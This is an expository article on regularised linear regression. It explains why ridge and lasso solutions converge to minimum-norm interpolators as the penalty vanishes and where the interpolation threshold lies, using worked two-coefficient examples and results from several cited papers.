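# Minimum-norm interpolators as the limit of vanishing regularisation, and the location of the interpolation threshold

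## What are regularised fitting, interpolation and the minimum-norm solution?

Regression predicts a number from a list of measured inputs, using a formula whose coefficients come from past examples. A formula with more coefficients than examples can usually reproduce every example exactly, in infinitely many ways. Each exact fit is called an interpolator. One way to choose a single fit is to add a penalty on the size of the coefficients and then shrink the penalty towards zero. The fit then approaches the interpolator with the smallest coefficients, the minimum-norm interpolator. As the number of examples grows, it eventually reaches the interpolation threshold, where at most one exact fit remains.

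### The linear model and the penalty

Suppose there are n examples, or samples, with d inputs each. The inputs fill a data matrix X with one row per sample and one column per input, and the observed outcomes, the labels, form a vector y of length n. A linear model predicts Xβ, where β is a vector of d coefficients. The standard assumption is that the labels come from some true coefficient vector β⋆ plus random error:

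y = Xβ⋆ + ε

Xβ⋆ is the signal and ε is the noise, whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Labels are noiseless if σ² = 0 and noisy otherwise. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) use this setting in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. Most of the exact results on linear regression near the threshold use it or a close variant.

Least squares chooses β to minimise the squared loss ‖y − Xβ‖², the sum over samples of the squared gap between label and prediction. This training loss measures the fit only on the samples used to choose β. The aim is a low excess risk, which is the expected squared gap between the fitted prediction and the true signal at a new input. Excess risk leaves out the noise in the new label, which no method could predict. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the excess risk of an estimate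 β̂ is ‖β̂ − β⋆‖², so an estimate predicts well exactly when it is close to the true coefficients β⋆.

Regularised empirical risk minimisation adds a cost for large coefficients to the training loss ("empirical risk" is another name for that loss). With squared loss and a squared ℓ2 penalty it becomes ridge regression, which minimises

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where ‖β‖ is the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the vector, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is β̂(λ) = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The inverse exists for every positive λ, because adding λ along the diagonal raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX to at least λ. Ridge regression therefore has exactly one solution however few samples there are. (Hastie and colleagues divide the squared loss by n, so their penalty strength equals λ/n in this notation. For a fixed data set the rescaling does not change the limit as λ shrinks.)

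Setting λ = 0 directly in the formula does not work when there are fewer samples than coefficients, because XᵀX then has no inverse. The unregularised squared loss has infinitely many minimisers in this case.

### A flat set of exact fits

An interpolator is a β that satisfies Xβ = y, a system of n linear equations in d unknowns. If n < d and the rows of X are linearly independent, as they almost surely are for Gaussian inputs, the system has infinitely many solutions for any labels y. Adding a vector v with Xv = 0 to an interpolator leaves the predictions on the training samples unchanged. These vectors form the null space of X, which has dimension d − n, and the set of interpolators is this null space shifted by any one interpolator. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, describe the data as determining the estimate only up to the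 null space. The squared loss on the training data is zero for every interpolator, so choosing between them requires a criterion from outside the data, such as a norm, which measures the size of a vector.

The smallest case has one sample and two coefficients. Let the inputs be 1 and 2 and the label 5, so that the only equation is

b₁ + 2b₂ = 5

With b₁ on the horizontal axis and b₂ on the vertical, the interpolators form an infinite straight line that crosses the axes at (0, 2.5) and (5, 0). The line includes (3, 1) and also (105, −50), which few people would want because its coefficients are so large. Moving along the line means adding multiples of the null direction (2, −1), so every interpolator has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t.

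The squared ℓ2 norm of that point is (1 + 2t)² + (2 − t)² = 5 + 5t². It is smallest at t = 0, which gives (1, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. A circle growing outwards from the origin first touches the line at (1, 2), where the radius is perpendicular to the line. The solution is a multiple of the input row. Likewise, when the rows of X are independent, the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, a combination of the rows of X with no component in the null space.

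Minimising the ℓ1 norm, |b₁| + |b₂|, gives a different solution. The norm is 3 at (1, 2) but only 2.5 at (0, 2.5), the smallest value on the line. The growing shape is now a diamond with its corners on the axes, and it meets the line at a corner. A unit of b₂ contributes 2 towards the required 5 and a unit of b₁ contributes 1, but both add the same amount to the ℓ1 norm, so the fit with the smallest norm uses b₂ alone. Under the squared ℓ2 norm, each further unit of the same coefficient adds more than the last, which favours using both coefficients. Minimising the ℓ∞ norm, the larger of |b₁| and |b₂|, makes the two coefficients equal.

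| Norm | Smallest interpolator | Prediction at the training input (1, 2) | Prediction at a new input (1, 0) | Prediction at a new input (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 2.5) | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

All three fits agree on the training sample but differ elsewhere, and which one predicts best depends on β⋆. If the label is noiseless and the true coefficients are (0, 2.5), the ℓ1 solution recovers both coefficients exactly from one sample, while the ℓ2 solution has an excess risk of 1.25 for uncorrelated inputs of unit variance. If the true coefficients are instead (1, 2), the ℓ2 solution is exact and the ℓ1 solution has an excess risk of 1.25.

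Kur and Pathak define the minimum-norm interpolator for any norm as a minimiser of that norm among all β with Xβ = y. The ℓ1 version, called basis pursuit, has a long history in signal processing and statistics. Closed formulas exist when the norm comes from an inner product, as the ℓ2 norm does, but generally not otherwise. For some norms, the minimiser may not be unique. If the equation were b₁ + b₂ = 5, for example, every point on the segment from (5, 0) to (0, 5) would have the minimum ℓ1 norm of 5. The ℓ2 minimiser is always unique, because the midpoint of two different interpolators with equal ℓ2 norm is also an interpolator and has a smaller norm.

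Hastie and colleagues extend the ℓ2 definition to data that no β fits exactly by taking the shortest vector among all minimisers of the squared loss. When X has independent columns, this is the ordinary least squares solution. They also call it the "ridgeless" estimator because ridge solutions converge to it as λ → 0+. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) states the corresponding result for general losses and penalties.

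The choice among exact fits matters because large models often fit their training data exactly, and zero training error does not show how well a model will predict. Hastie and colleagues recall a 2016 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained state-of-the-art neural networks to zero error even on entirely random labels. A network can also have many exact fits, though they do not usually lie on a straight line. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes how, with far more parameters than data, the minimisers of the training loss typically form connected surfaces rather than isolated points. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much the choice can affect prediction error, using linear regression with noiseless labels, far more coefficients than samples,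 and a β⋆ with few non-zero entries. The fit minimises a blend of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, controlled by one parameter. Although the training error vanishes on both sides of a critical value of that parameter, the fit recovers β⋆ on one side, while on the other its error is as large as that of predicting zero everywhere.

### Sample ratio and the high-dimensional limit

Each additional sample adds an equation that an interpolator must satisfy. In the example, a second sample with inputs (1, −1) and label −1 gives the line b₁ − b₂ = −1, which crosses the first at (1, 2), so that point is the only exact fit. A third sample with inputs (1, 1) gives a line through the same point if its label is exactly 3. If noise makes the label 3.1, the three lines have no common point and no interpolator exists.

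The same happens in higher dimensions. With noiseless labels, β⋆ itself solves Xβ = y, so an exact fit exists for any number of samples. With noisy labels and n > d, the possible prediction vectors Xβ fill only a d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. Continuous noise almost surely puts y outside that subspace, so no exact fit exists.

The important quantity is therefore the sample ratio n/d, the number of samples divided by the number of coefficients. Hastie and colleagues use its reciprocal, d/n, so the models with the most coefficients per sample are on the right of their plots. The natural ratio depends on the model. In a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs, the predictions depend on the weights only through a symmetric d × d matrix, which has about d²/2 distinct entries. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures sample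 size for these quadratic networks by n/d².

Most exact results concern the high-dimensional limit, in which n and d grow together (n like d² for quadratic networks) while the sample ratio stays fixed. For a finite random data set, the excess risk varies from one draw to the next, and so may the sample size at which exact fits disappear. These fluctuations vanish in the limit, so the risk follows a definite curve and the threshold is a definite number. Erba and colleagues found excellent agreement between their limiting formulas and simulations at sizes as moderate as d = 50.

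### Two meanings of the interpolation threshold

Writers use "interpolation threshold" in two senses, the first of which concerns whether an exact fit exists. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified attention layer, the component of a language model that weighs the parts of a sequence against one another, and defines the threshold as the largest number of samples the layer can fit perfectly. As the penalty vanishes, the training loss tends to zero below this threshold but stays positive above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the threshold intuitively as the point where the model has just enough degrees of freedom to fit the sample. Its location matters in practice because, with noisy labels, the test error of the minimum-norm fit tends to peak there, as part of the pattern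 called double descent.

Erba and colleagues use the other sense, defining the threshold as the sample ratio at which the set of interpolators shrinks to a single point. Beyond it, the training loss has one minimiser. If the labels are noisy, the loss at this minimiser is positive, so no exact fit exists. If they are noiseless, the minimiser fits the data exactly and has zero test error.

For linear regression with noisy labels and generic inputs, both definitions give n = d. With noiseless labels, an exact fit exists at every sample size, so the existence definition gives no finite threshold, but the fit still becomes unique at n = d. The threshold is therefore usually taken to be the point where exact fits stop existing if labels are noisy, and the point where the exact fit becomes unique if they are noiseless. Martin and colleagues connect the two definitions for quadratic networks, where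 their threshold formula, applied to noisy labels, gives the largest sample ratio at which the training loss is still zero.

When the coefficients are constrained, the numbers of equations and unknowns can fail to determine how many exact fits exist. If b₁ and b₂ must not be negative, the exact fits to b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 form a finite segment from (0, 2.5) to (5, 0). If the label is 0 instead of 5, the only exact fit is (0, 0), although there is still one equation for two unknowns. If the label is −5, there is no exact fit. Quadratic networks have a constraint of this type because the matrix that determines their predictions cannot have negative eigenvalues. Erba and colleagues find that the threshold can fall well below the number of free parameters.

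Many sets of network weights produce the same predictions, so a claim of uniqueness has to be about the predictions, or about the matrix that determines them. The claim is best supported when the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, because the exact fits then form a convex set. For narrower networks, Martin and colleagues only conjecture that the fit becomes unique at the threshold. Their argument covers only the neighbourhood of the solution that training reaches, so other, separate minimisers might exist.

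The recovery threshold is separate from both of these senses. It is the sample ratio above which the minimum-norm interpolator is correct, meaning that it equals β⋆ when the data are noiseless. It cannot lie above the uniqueness threshold, because when noiseless labels have only one exact fit, that fit must be β⋆. But it can lie below the uniqueness threshold. In the two-coefficient example with true coefficients (0, 2.5), the ℓ1 solution is correct even though a line of wrong exact fits remains.

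All of these definitions assume that an exact fit with finite coefficients exists, which is easy to take for granted with squared loss. *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025) points to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting categories, where the training loss can approach zero only as the coefficients grow without bound. Most classical studies of double descent nevertheless place the threshold where zero training loss becomes attainable, without considering whether the norm stays finite. If it does not, there is no minimum-norm interpolator for the regularised solution to converge to as the penalty vanishes.

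## Why does vanishing regularisation select the minimum-norm interpolator?

When λ is small, the training loss dominates the objective, so the penalised solution must fit almost as well as any coefficients can. Among coefficient vectors that fit equally well, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest objective for every λ > 0. As λ → 0+, the solution approaches the smallest-norm vector among those that fit best. The proof is short and applies far beyond ridge regression.

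### The general argument

Write L(β) for the training loss and Ω(β) for the penalty, and let β̂(λ) minimise L(β) + λΩ(β). Martin and colleagues prove the result, which they describe as already known, under these assumptions:

- L and Ω are continuous and never negative.
- Ω is coercive, meaning that it grows without bound as the coefficients do.
- L attains its minimum, so some finite β has the smallest possible loss, L_min.

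Every limit point of β̂(λ) as λ shrinks to zero minimises L and has the smallest penalty of all the minimisers of L. A limit point here is a vector that β̂(λ) approaches along some sequence of penalty strengths λ shrinking to zero. If only one minimiser of L has the smallest penalty, β̂(λ) converges to it. Neither L nor the penalty has to be convex for these results to hold.

For the proof, let β° be a minimiser of L with the least penalty. Since β̂(λ) minimises the total, its total is no larger than that of β°:

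L(β̂(λ)) + λΩ(β̂(λ)) ≤ L_min + λΩ(β°)

The loss at β̂(λ) is at least L_min, so cancelling it against the L_min on the right leaves Ω(β̂(λ)) ≤ Ω(β°). The penalised solution therefore never has a larger penalty than β°. Dropping the non-negative penalty term on the left instead gives L(β̂(λ)) − L_min ≤ λΩ(β°), so the surplus loss is at most λ times a constant.

Because Ω is coercive, the first inequality implies that β̂(λ) stays in one bounded region for every λ. Any sequence of penalty strengths shrinking to zero therefore has a subsequence along which β̂(λ) converges to some vector β̄. By continuity, the second inequality gives L(β̄) = L_min and the first gives Ω(β̄) ≤ Ω(β°), so β̄ has the smallest penalty among minimisers of the loss. If β° is the only such vector, it is the only limit point of the bounded path β̂(λ), which therefore converges to β° as λ → 0.

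When exact fits exist, L_min is zero for squared loss and the minimisers of L are the interpolators. With Ω(β) = ‖β‖², the limit is the unique ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator. When noisy labels rule out an exact fit, the limit is the minimum-norm least squares solution, by the same argument. The proof also holds under constraints such as non-negative coefficients, provided the allowed set is closed.

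### Ridge regression through singular values

For ridge regression, a formula shows the convergence directly. The singular value decomposition writes X as a sum of terms s·uvᵀ. The vectors v are perpendicular directions of length one in the space of coefficients, the vectors u are the same in the space of samples, and each singular value s ≥ 0 measures how strongly a change in β along v alters the predictions along u. Substituting this into the ridge solution gives

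β̂(λ) = Σ [s / (s² + λ)] (uᵀy) v

with one term for each direction. As λ → 0+, the factor s/(s² + λ) tends to 1/s if s is positive. If s = 0, the factor is 0 for every positive λ, so it stays 0 in the limit. The directions with s = 0 make up the null space of X, so the limit has no component there. The matrix that maps y to this limit is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse of X. When the rows of X are independent it equals Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, the matrix in the formula for the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator.

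The same factors give the rate of convergence. Along a direction with singular value s, the ridge solution has reached the fraction s²/(s² + λ) of its limit, and the missing fraction is λ/(s² + λ). If s_min is the smallest non-zero singular value, then

‖β̂(λ) − β̂(0+)‖ ≤ [λ / (s_min² + λ)] ‖β̂(0+)‖

A penalty is therefore small only when it is much less than s_min². With λ = 0.01, the solution's component along a direction with s = 1 is within 1% of its limit, but its component along a direction with s = 0.1 is only half its limit.

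For large Gaussian data matrices whose entries have variance one, s_min is close to |√d − √n|. With n = 1,000 and d = 4,000, s_min² is about 1,000, so λ = 1 leaves a gap of at most about 0.1%. With d = 1,100, s_min² is only about 2.4, and the same penalty shrinks the coefficient along the weakest direction by about 30%. Convergence is therefore slowest when the number of coefficients is close to the number of samples.

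Training error can be low while the path is still far from its limit. If s = 0.1 and uᵀy = 0.1, the limiting coefficient along v is 1. At λ = 0.01 the coefficient is only 0.5, but the training residual along u is already as small as 0.05. Kur and colleagues find an extreme form of this with ℓ1 penalties and noiseless labels from a sparse signal, where prediction error changes much faster than training error near interpolation.

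### Two paths to different interpolators

The equation b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 has one sample and one non-zero singular value, √5. Its ridge solution is

β̂(λ) = (1, 2) · 5/(5 + λ)

The path runs straight from the origin towards (1, 2).

The lasso replaces the squared ℓ2 penalty with the ℓ1 norm, and so minimises (5 − b₁ − 2b₂)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂|). Here b₁ stays at zero, for the same reason that the smallest exact fit in the ℓ1 norm uses b₂ alone. Setting the derivative with respect to b₂ to zero gives 4(5 − 2b₂) = λ, and the path is

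β̂(λ) = (0, 2.5 − λ/8)

for λ up to 20, beyond which both coefficients are zero.

| λ | Ridge solution | Ridge residual | Lasso solution | Lasso residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.500, 1.000) | 2.5 | (0, 1.875) | 1.25 |
| 1 | (0.833, 1.667) | 0.83 | (0, 2.375) | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | (0.980, 1.961) | 0.098 | (0, 2.488) | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | (0.998, 1.996) | 0.010 | (0, 2.499) | 0.0025 |
| → 0+ | (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

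The residuals shrink roughly in proportion to λ, so the squared losses shrink like λ², faster than the general bound guarantees. The bound is loose because it omits the penalty of β̂(λ), which approaches the penalty of β° as λ vanishes.

### Why the limit differs from setting λ to zero

At λ = 0, the objective is the training loss alone. If the loss has a single minimiser, the penalised solutions converge to it as λ → 0, so setting λ = 0 gives the same result as taking the limit. When there are many minimisers, setting λ = 0 does not determine which one to use. In the example, the solution is a single point for every positive λ but an entire line at λ = 0. What an unpenalised training run returns then depends on the algorithm and its starting point.

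Training time introduces a second limit. If an algorithm descends the gradient of the ridge objective continuously in time, the component of β along a null direction shrinks like e^(−2λt), where t is the training time, because only the penalty has a slope in that direction. With λ = 0.001, this component takes about 350 units of time to halve. Stopping much earlier leaves a fit that still depends on the starting point, even if the training error is already negligible. Martin and colleagues therefore let training time go to infinity first and λ to zero second, and they do not expect the result to match training with no penalty.

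An algorithm can also reduce the penalty while it runs, if it does so slowly enough. In the continuous-time case above, the surviving fraction of the null component is exp(−2∫λ(t)dt). This tends to zero if λ(t) falls like 1/t, but not if it falls like 1/t², because the integral is then finite. Methods with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next, can reduce the penalty faster. *A proximal-gradient inertial algorithm with Tikhonov regularization* (László, 2024) analyses one such method for convex objectives, with a squared ℓ2 penalty proportional to 1/kᵖ at step k. The iterates converge to the minimum-norm minimiser if p < 2q, where q is a momentum setting between 1/2 and 1. For p ≥ 2q, the theorem guarantees only that the objective approaches its minimum, not that the iterates converge to a particular minimiser.

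### When a positive penalty already gives an exact fit

With squared loss, every positive λ leaves some training error unless all the labels are zero. Shrinking an interpolator β° to (1 − t)β° changes its predictions from y to (1 − t)y, which raises the squared loss from 0 to t²‖y‖². The penalty falls by an amount roughly proportional to t. For small enough t, the penalty therefore falls by more than the loss rises, so no interpolator can minimise the penalised objective.

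With the square-root loss ‖y − Xβ‖, the length of the residual vector, the same shrinkage raises the loss by t‖y‖. The penalty falls in proportion to t as well, so λ determines whether shrinking lowers the total. In the example, the objective becomes |5 − b₁ − 2b₂| + λ‖β‖. Its minimiser is exactly (1, 2) for every λ between 0 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and (0, 0) for every larger λ. With an ℓ1 penalty, the minimiser is (0, 2.5) for every λ between 0 and 2.

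A short calculation extends this to any data matrix with independent rows. Let w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so that the ℓ2 minimum-norm interpolator is β° = Xᵀw. For any β,

‖β‖‖β°‖ ≥ βᵀβ° = yᵀw − (y − Xβ)ᵀw ≥ ‖β°‖² − ‖y − Xβ‖‖w‖

Dividing by ‖β°‖ shows that a unit of training error can reduce the norm by at most ‖w‖/‖β°‖. If λ is below ‖β°‖/‖w‖, the penalty falls by less than the training error rises, so β° is the unique solution. This critical value lies between the smallest and largest singular values of X, so it can also become small when n is close to d. The argument requires an exact fit, because the square-root loss has a kink only where the residual is zero. If noisy labels make an exact fit impossible, the loss is smooth at its minimum, and a positive penalty again moves the solution away from that minimum.

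Crossing the critical value can change the fit abruptly. Kur and colleagues show this in the same sparse, noiseless problem for which they blended the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. They use the square-root loss with a plain ℓ1 penalty and scale λ so that the critical value is 1. In the limit of large problems, the solution recovers the signal when λ is below 1, but when λ is above 1, its training and prediction errors are as large as those of predicting zero everywhere.

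Adversarial training, which fits a model to the worst small change in its inputs, has a similar threshold. If an adversary may move the single input (1, 2) by a distance of up to δ, the worst squared error is (|5 − b₁ − 2b₂| + δ‖β‖)². This is the square of the objective above with λ = δ, so the fit is exactly (1, 2) for every δ below √5. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) proves that when there are more coefficients than samples, minimum-norm interpolators solve the adversarial problem for all δ below a threshold. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) includes plots of training error in which ridge and lasso approach interpolation gradually, while adversarial training reaches it suddenly.

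*Exact Regularization of Convex Programs* (Friedlander and Tseng, 2006) gives a general condition for this behaviour, which is called exact regularisation. Let m(t) be the least penalty possible when the loss may exceed its minimum by up to t. For convex losses and penalties, regularisation is exact if and only if m(t) ≥ m(0) − μt for some finite μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. The penalised solutions are then the least-penalty minimisers of the loss for every λ < 1/μ. In the example with the ℓ2 norm as the penalty, the square-root loss gives m(t) = (5 − t)/√5, so μ = 1/√5 and the threshold is √5, as before. Squared loss gives m(t) = (5 − √t)/√5, whose slope is infinite at t = 0, so no finite μ exists.

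Friedlander and Tseng also relate the rate of convergence to how fast the loss rises away from its set of minimisers. If it rises at least in proportion to the distance from that set, small penalties are exact. If it rises at least in proportion to the squared distance, the penalised solution's distance from the set is at most proportional to λ, which agrees with the ridge calculation.

Exactness is common when the loss and the constraints have flat faces. Shen, Hu and Kammara (2020), in *Column Partition based Distributed Algorithms for Coupled Convex Sparse Optimization*, prove it for convex losses made of finitely many linear pieces, such as the sum of absolute residuals, with linear constraints and any coercive convex penalty. Friedlander and Tseng minimised the sum of absolute residuals for 20 systems of equations with no exact solution, using an ℓ1 penalty set to half its computed threshold.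 Every penalised solution attained the minimum of the unpenalised loss, and 12 of the 20 had fewer non-zero coefficients than the solution found without a penalty.

Curved constraints can prevent exactness even when the loss is linear. In an example from Friedlander and Tseng, the unknown is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the loss is one diagonal entry, and the penalty favours an off-diagonal entry near 1. When the other diagonal entry is 1, moving the off-diagonal entry from zero to a small value a forces the loss up by only a². The penalty falls in proportion to a, so the regularised solution converges to the least-penalty minimiser but never equals it. Quadratic networks have the same kind of constraint on the matrix that determines their predictions.

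Even where exactness holds, the threshold may be tiny. In *Average-Case Thresholds for Exact Regularization of Linear Programs*, Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues (2025) study linear objectives with random Gaussian coefficients. In one case, there are d variables, each between −1 and 1, and the penalty is half the squared ℓ2 norm. Without the penalty, every variable equals 1 or −1 at the minimum. With it, a variable keeps that value only while λ is below the absolute value of its coefficient, so the threshold is the smallest absolute value among the d coefficients. They prove that the average threshold is at least 1/(4d), and that no bound of a better order in d is possible. In general, computing the threshold requires solving the unpenalised problem first. Some penalties have no positive threshold. For example, an entropy penalty on probabilities has an infinite slope at the corners, where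 linear objectives usually have their minima.

### Where the argument weakens or fails

If several minimisers of the loss share the least penalty, every limit point is one of them, but the theorem does not determine which. For b₁ + b₂ = 5, the lasso solutions at a given λ below 10 are all the non-negative pairs with b₁ + b₂ = 5 − λ/2. An algorithm that kept alternating between (5 − λ/2, 0) and (0, 5 − λ/2) as λ shrank to 0 would not converge, although every solution it returned would be optimal. Shen and colleagues show that all lasso solutions for the same data and λ make the same training predictions and have the same ℓ1 norm, so the choice among them matters only for predictions on new inputs.

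A second, much smaller penalty can break the tie. Adding a multiple of ‖β‖² to the ℓ1 norm, with b₁ + b₂ = 5 as an exact constraint, gives (2.5, 2.5), the shortest of the tied solutions. Shen and colleagues prove that a small enough second penalty selects the shortest solution in general for ℓ1 minimisation under exact linear constraints. Adding the same penalty to the lasso does not give an exact lasso solution, because the squared loss does not fix b₁ + b₂ and the extra penalty shrinks it.

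If the loss has no minimiser, as can happen in logistic regression, there is no β° to compare with and the proof does not apply. With one sample, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−b)). Under a penalty λb², the best b is about 2.8 at λ = 10⁻², 6.6 at λ = 10⁻⁴ and 10.7 at λ = 10⁻⁶. As λ goes to 0, the coefficient grows without bound, so only its direction can converge. For separable classes, the limit is the direction with the largest margin.

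A penalty that is not coercive can cause the opposite problem, in which the unpenalised loss has a minimum but the penalised objective does not. Friedlander and Tseng minimise x₃ − x₂ subject to √(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ x₃, with a penalty |x₁ − 1| that ignores the other two variables. The unpenalised minimum of 0 occurs wherever x₁ = 0 and x₂ = x₃ ≥ 0. With any positive penalty strength, the objective can approach 0 only if x₁ approaches 1 and x₂ grows without bound.

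The theorem also assumes that β̂(λ) is a global minimiser, but training on a non-convex loss may stop at a local one. For example, a model with one coefficient b that predicts b² − 2b for a sample with label 3 fits it exactly at b = −1 and b = 3. With squared loss and a small penalty λb², the objective has a local minimum near each of these values. Gradient descent from b = 4 with small steps stops near 3, and as λ → 0+ those stopping points converge to 3. This limit fits the data exactly but has three times the norm of the other fit, so checking for low training error does not detect this failure.

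For quadratic networks, Martin and colleagues can link the limit of training to the minimum-norm interpolator only if the network has at least as many hidden units as the rank of the matrix that minimises the penalised loss when width is unrestricted. For narrower networks, their analysis of training with a little added noise suggests that training still reaches a global minimum, but this depends on unproved simplifications of the dynamics. Different weights that give the same matrix have the same ℓ2 norm, so the minimum-norm weights are never unique unless they are all zero, although the predictions may be unique.

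Even for convex problems, numerical accuracy has to improve as λ shrinks. If an algorithm stops when the penalised objective is still η above its minimum, the first inequality in the proof weakens to Ω(β) ≤ Ω(β°) + η/λ. At λ = 10⁻⁶, an error of 10⁻⁶ in the objective therefore allows the penalty to exceed Ω(β°) by as much as 1. Convergence to the minimum-norm solution is guaranteed only if η/λ also tends to zero.

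### Shrinking the noise together with the penalty

The same limit is older and better known in the theory of inverse problems, which aims to reconstruct an object from indirect measurements. In *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) give the example of reconstructing the density of body tissue from X-rays, and explain that the inverse mapping may be ill-defined or discontinuous, so a reconstruction requires prior assumptions about the object. A squared ℓ2 penalty, which this field calls Tikhonov regularisation, is one way to impose them.

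In classical convergence results, the noise and the penalty vanish together. The ridge factor s/(s² + λ) is at most 1/(2√λ), so noise of total length η moves the ridge solution by at most η/(2√λ). As λ → 0+, the part of the solution that comes from the signal converges to the minimum-norm solution of the noiseless equations, so the whole estimate converges to it if λ and η/√λ both tend to zero. Choosing λ = η is enough, since the noise then contributes at most √η/2. Reducing λ much faster than η² would remove this guarantee. In tomography and other problems with infinitely many unknowns, the singular values come arbitrarily close to zero, so with such a small λ, small measurement errors could produce arbitrarily large reconstruction errors.

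In the regression problem, σ² stays fixed while λ vanishes. The limit exists for any finite data set and is the projection of β⋆ onto the row space of X plus a noise term. The expected squared length of the noise term is σ² Σ 1/s², summed over the non-zero singular values. A singular value of 0.1 contributes 100σ². At λ = 0.01, it would contribute only 25σ², but the signal along the same direction would be halved.

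## Up to what sample size can linear regression fit its data exactly?

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, linear regression can exactly fit noisy labels when there are no more samples than coefficients (n ≤ d). The proof uses only the rank of the data matrix X, which is its number of linearly independent rows. This always equals its number of linearly independent columns, so the rank is at most the smaller of n and d.

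### The rank argument

Each prediction vector Xβ is a linear combination of the columns of X, with the coefficients in β as weights. These vectors form a subspace of n-dimensional space whose dimension is the rank of X. Linear regression can fit a label vector y exactly if and only if y lies in this subspace.

If n ≤ d and the rows are independent, the rank is n and the subspace is the whole space. Every label vector then has an exact fit, even pure noise. If n > d, the subspace has dimension at most d. With continuous noise, y almost surely lies outside it, because a subspace of lower dimension has zero volume in the whole space.

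The earlier example with two coefficients had three samples, with inputs (1, 2), (1, −1) and (1, 1). Twice the first row plus the second equals three times the third, so the labels have an exact fit only if

2y₁ + y₂ − 3y₃ = 0

The labels 5, −1 and 3 satisfy this condition, but 5, −1 and 3.1 do not. With Gaussian noise, the left side is a Gaussian variable with variance 14σ², so it is almost never exactly zero. The noise must be continuous for this to hold. If each error were −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the condition would hold for 3 of the 27 combinations, so an exact fit would exist one time in nine.

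Each sample beyond the first d adds another such condition. Least squares fits only the part of the noise inside the d-dimensional subspace, so the smallest possible squared loss averages (n − d)σ² when the columns are independent. With d = 1,000, the training error per sample averages only 0.1% of σ² at n = 1,001, 9% at n = 1,100 and 50% at n = 2,000. Because the training error rises gradually even though exact fits disappear abruptly, an experimenter who counts "nearly zero" error as interpolation will place the threshold too high.

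### Why existence and uniqueness agree at n = d

With noiseless labels, the true coefficient vector β⋆ fits the data exactly at every sample size, so the minimum training loss is always zero and can't be used to locate where n passes d. Only the uniqueness of the exact fit can change. The null space of X has dimension d minus the rank of X, so the fit is unique only if the rank is d.

Every label vector has an exact fit when X has rank n, and any exact fit is unique when X has rank d. For generic inputs, the rank is the smaller of n and d, so an exact fit always exists when n ≤ d and is unique, if one exists, when n ≥ d. Both rank conditions hold only when X is square and invertible.

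| Sample size | Exact fits to noisy labels | Exact fits to noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|
| n < d | Infinitely many | Infinitely many, including β⋆ |
| n = d | One, β⋆ + X⁻¹ε | One, β⋆ |
| n > d | None | One, β⋆ |

At n = d, the only exact fit to noisy labels fits all of the noise through its coefficients, which is why the test error peaks there. This threshold is the same for every β⋆ and every nonzero noise variance σ². Erba and colleagues contrast linear ridge regression and kernel methods with quadratic networks, where the threshold depends on the structure of the function that generates the labels. If the coefficients are constrained, the sample size at which an exact fit becomes unique can also differ from the one beyond which no exact fit exists.

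The noiseless column of the table is for models that include every input that affects the labels. Hastie and colleagues also study a misspecified case, in which the regression uses only some of the relevant inputs and the missing ones act like noise. If the two-coefficient example had only its first coefficient, the first sample would require b₁ = 5 and the second b₁ = −1, so no exact fit would exist beyond one sample, even though the labels contain no random error.

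### What moves the threshold

Unequal variances and correlations among the inputs do not change the threshold if their covariance matrix Σ is invertible. X then equals a matrix of uncorrelated inputs multiplied by the square root of Σ, and multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019), the sizes of the eigenvalues of Σ are central to how much the fitted noise harms prediction. However, Gaussian data have many exact fits whenever the rank of Σ exceeds n.

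A covariance of rank r < d moves the threshold from d to r. Inputs with mean zero then lie in an r-dimensional subspace, so X can have at most r linearly independent rows. Suppose 30 of a table's 100 columns are copies of other columns in different units, and r = 70. Noisy labels then have an exact fit only up to n = 70. With noiseless labels, the predictions become unique at n = 70, since future inputs lie in the same subspace. The coefficients never become unique, because shifting weight between a column and its copy can leave every prediction unchanged.

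Small measurement errors in the copies would restore the threshold to 100, but a ridge penalty could easily hide this. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.001, the data matrix for 85 samples would have 15 singular values below about 0.01. At λ = 0.01, the ridge solution would reach at most about 1% of its λ → 0 limit along those directions, so its training error would look much like that of a model with a threshold of 70.

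The same reasoning applies when an analyst combines two sets of measurements. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026) models the second set as a linear function of the first plus an independent part. The rank of the joint covariance is the rank of the first set's covariance plus that of the independent part. If the second set has no independent part, adding it doesn't change the threshold, no matter how many columns it has. An independent part of rank 20 raises the threshold by 20, however small its variance.

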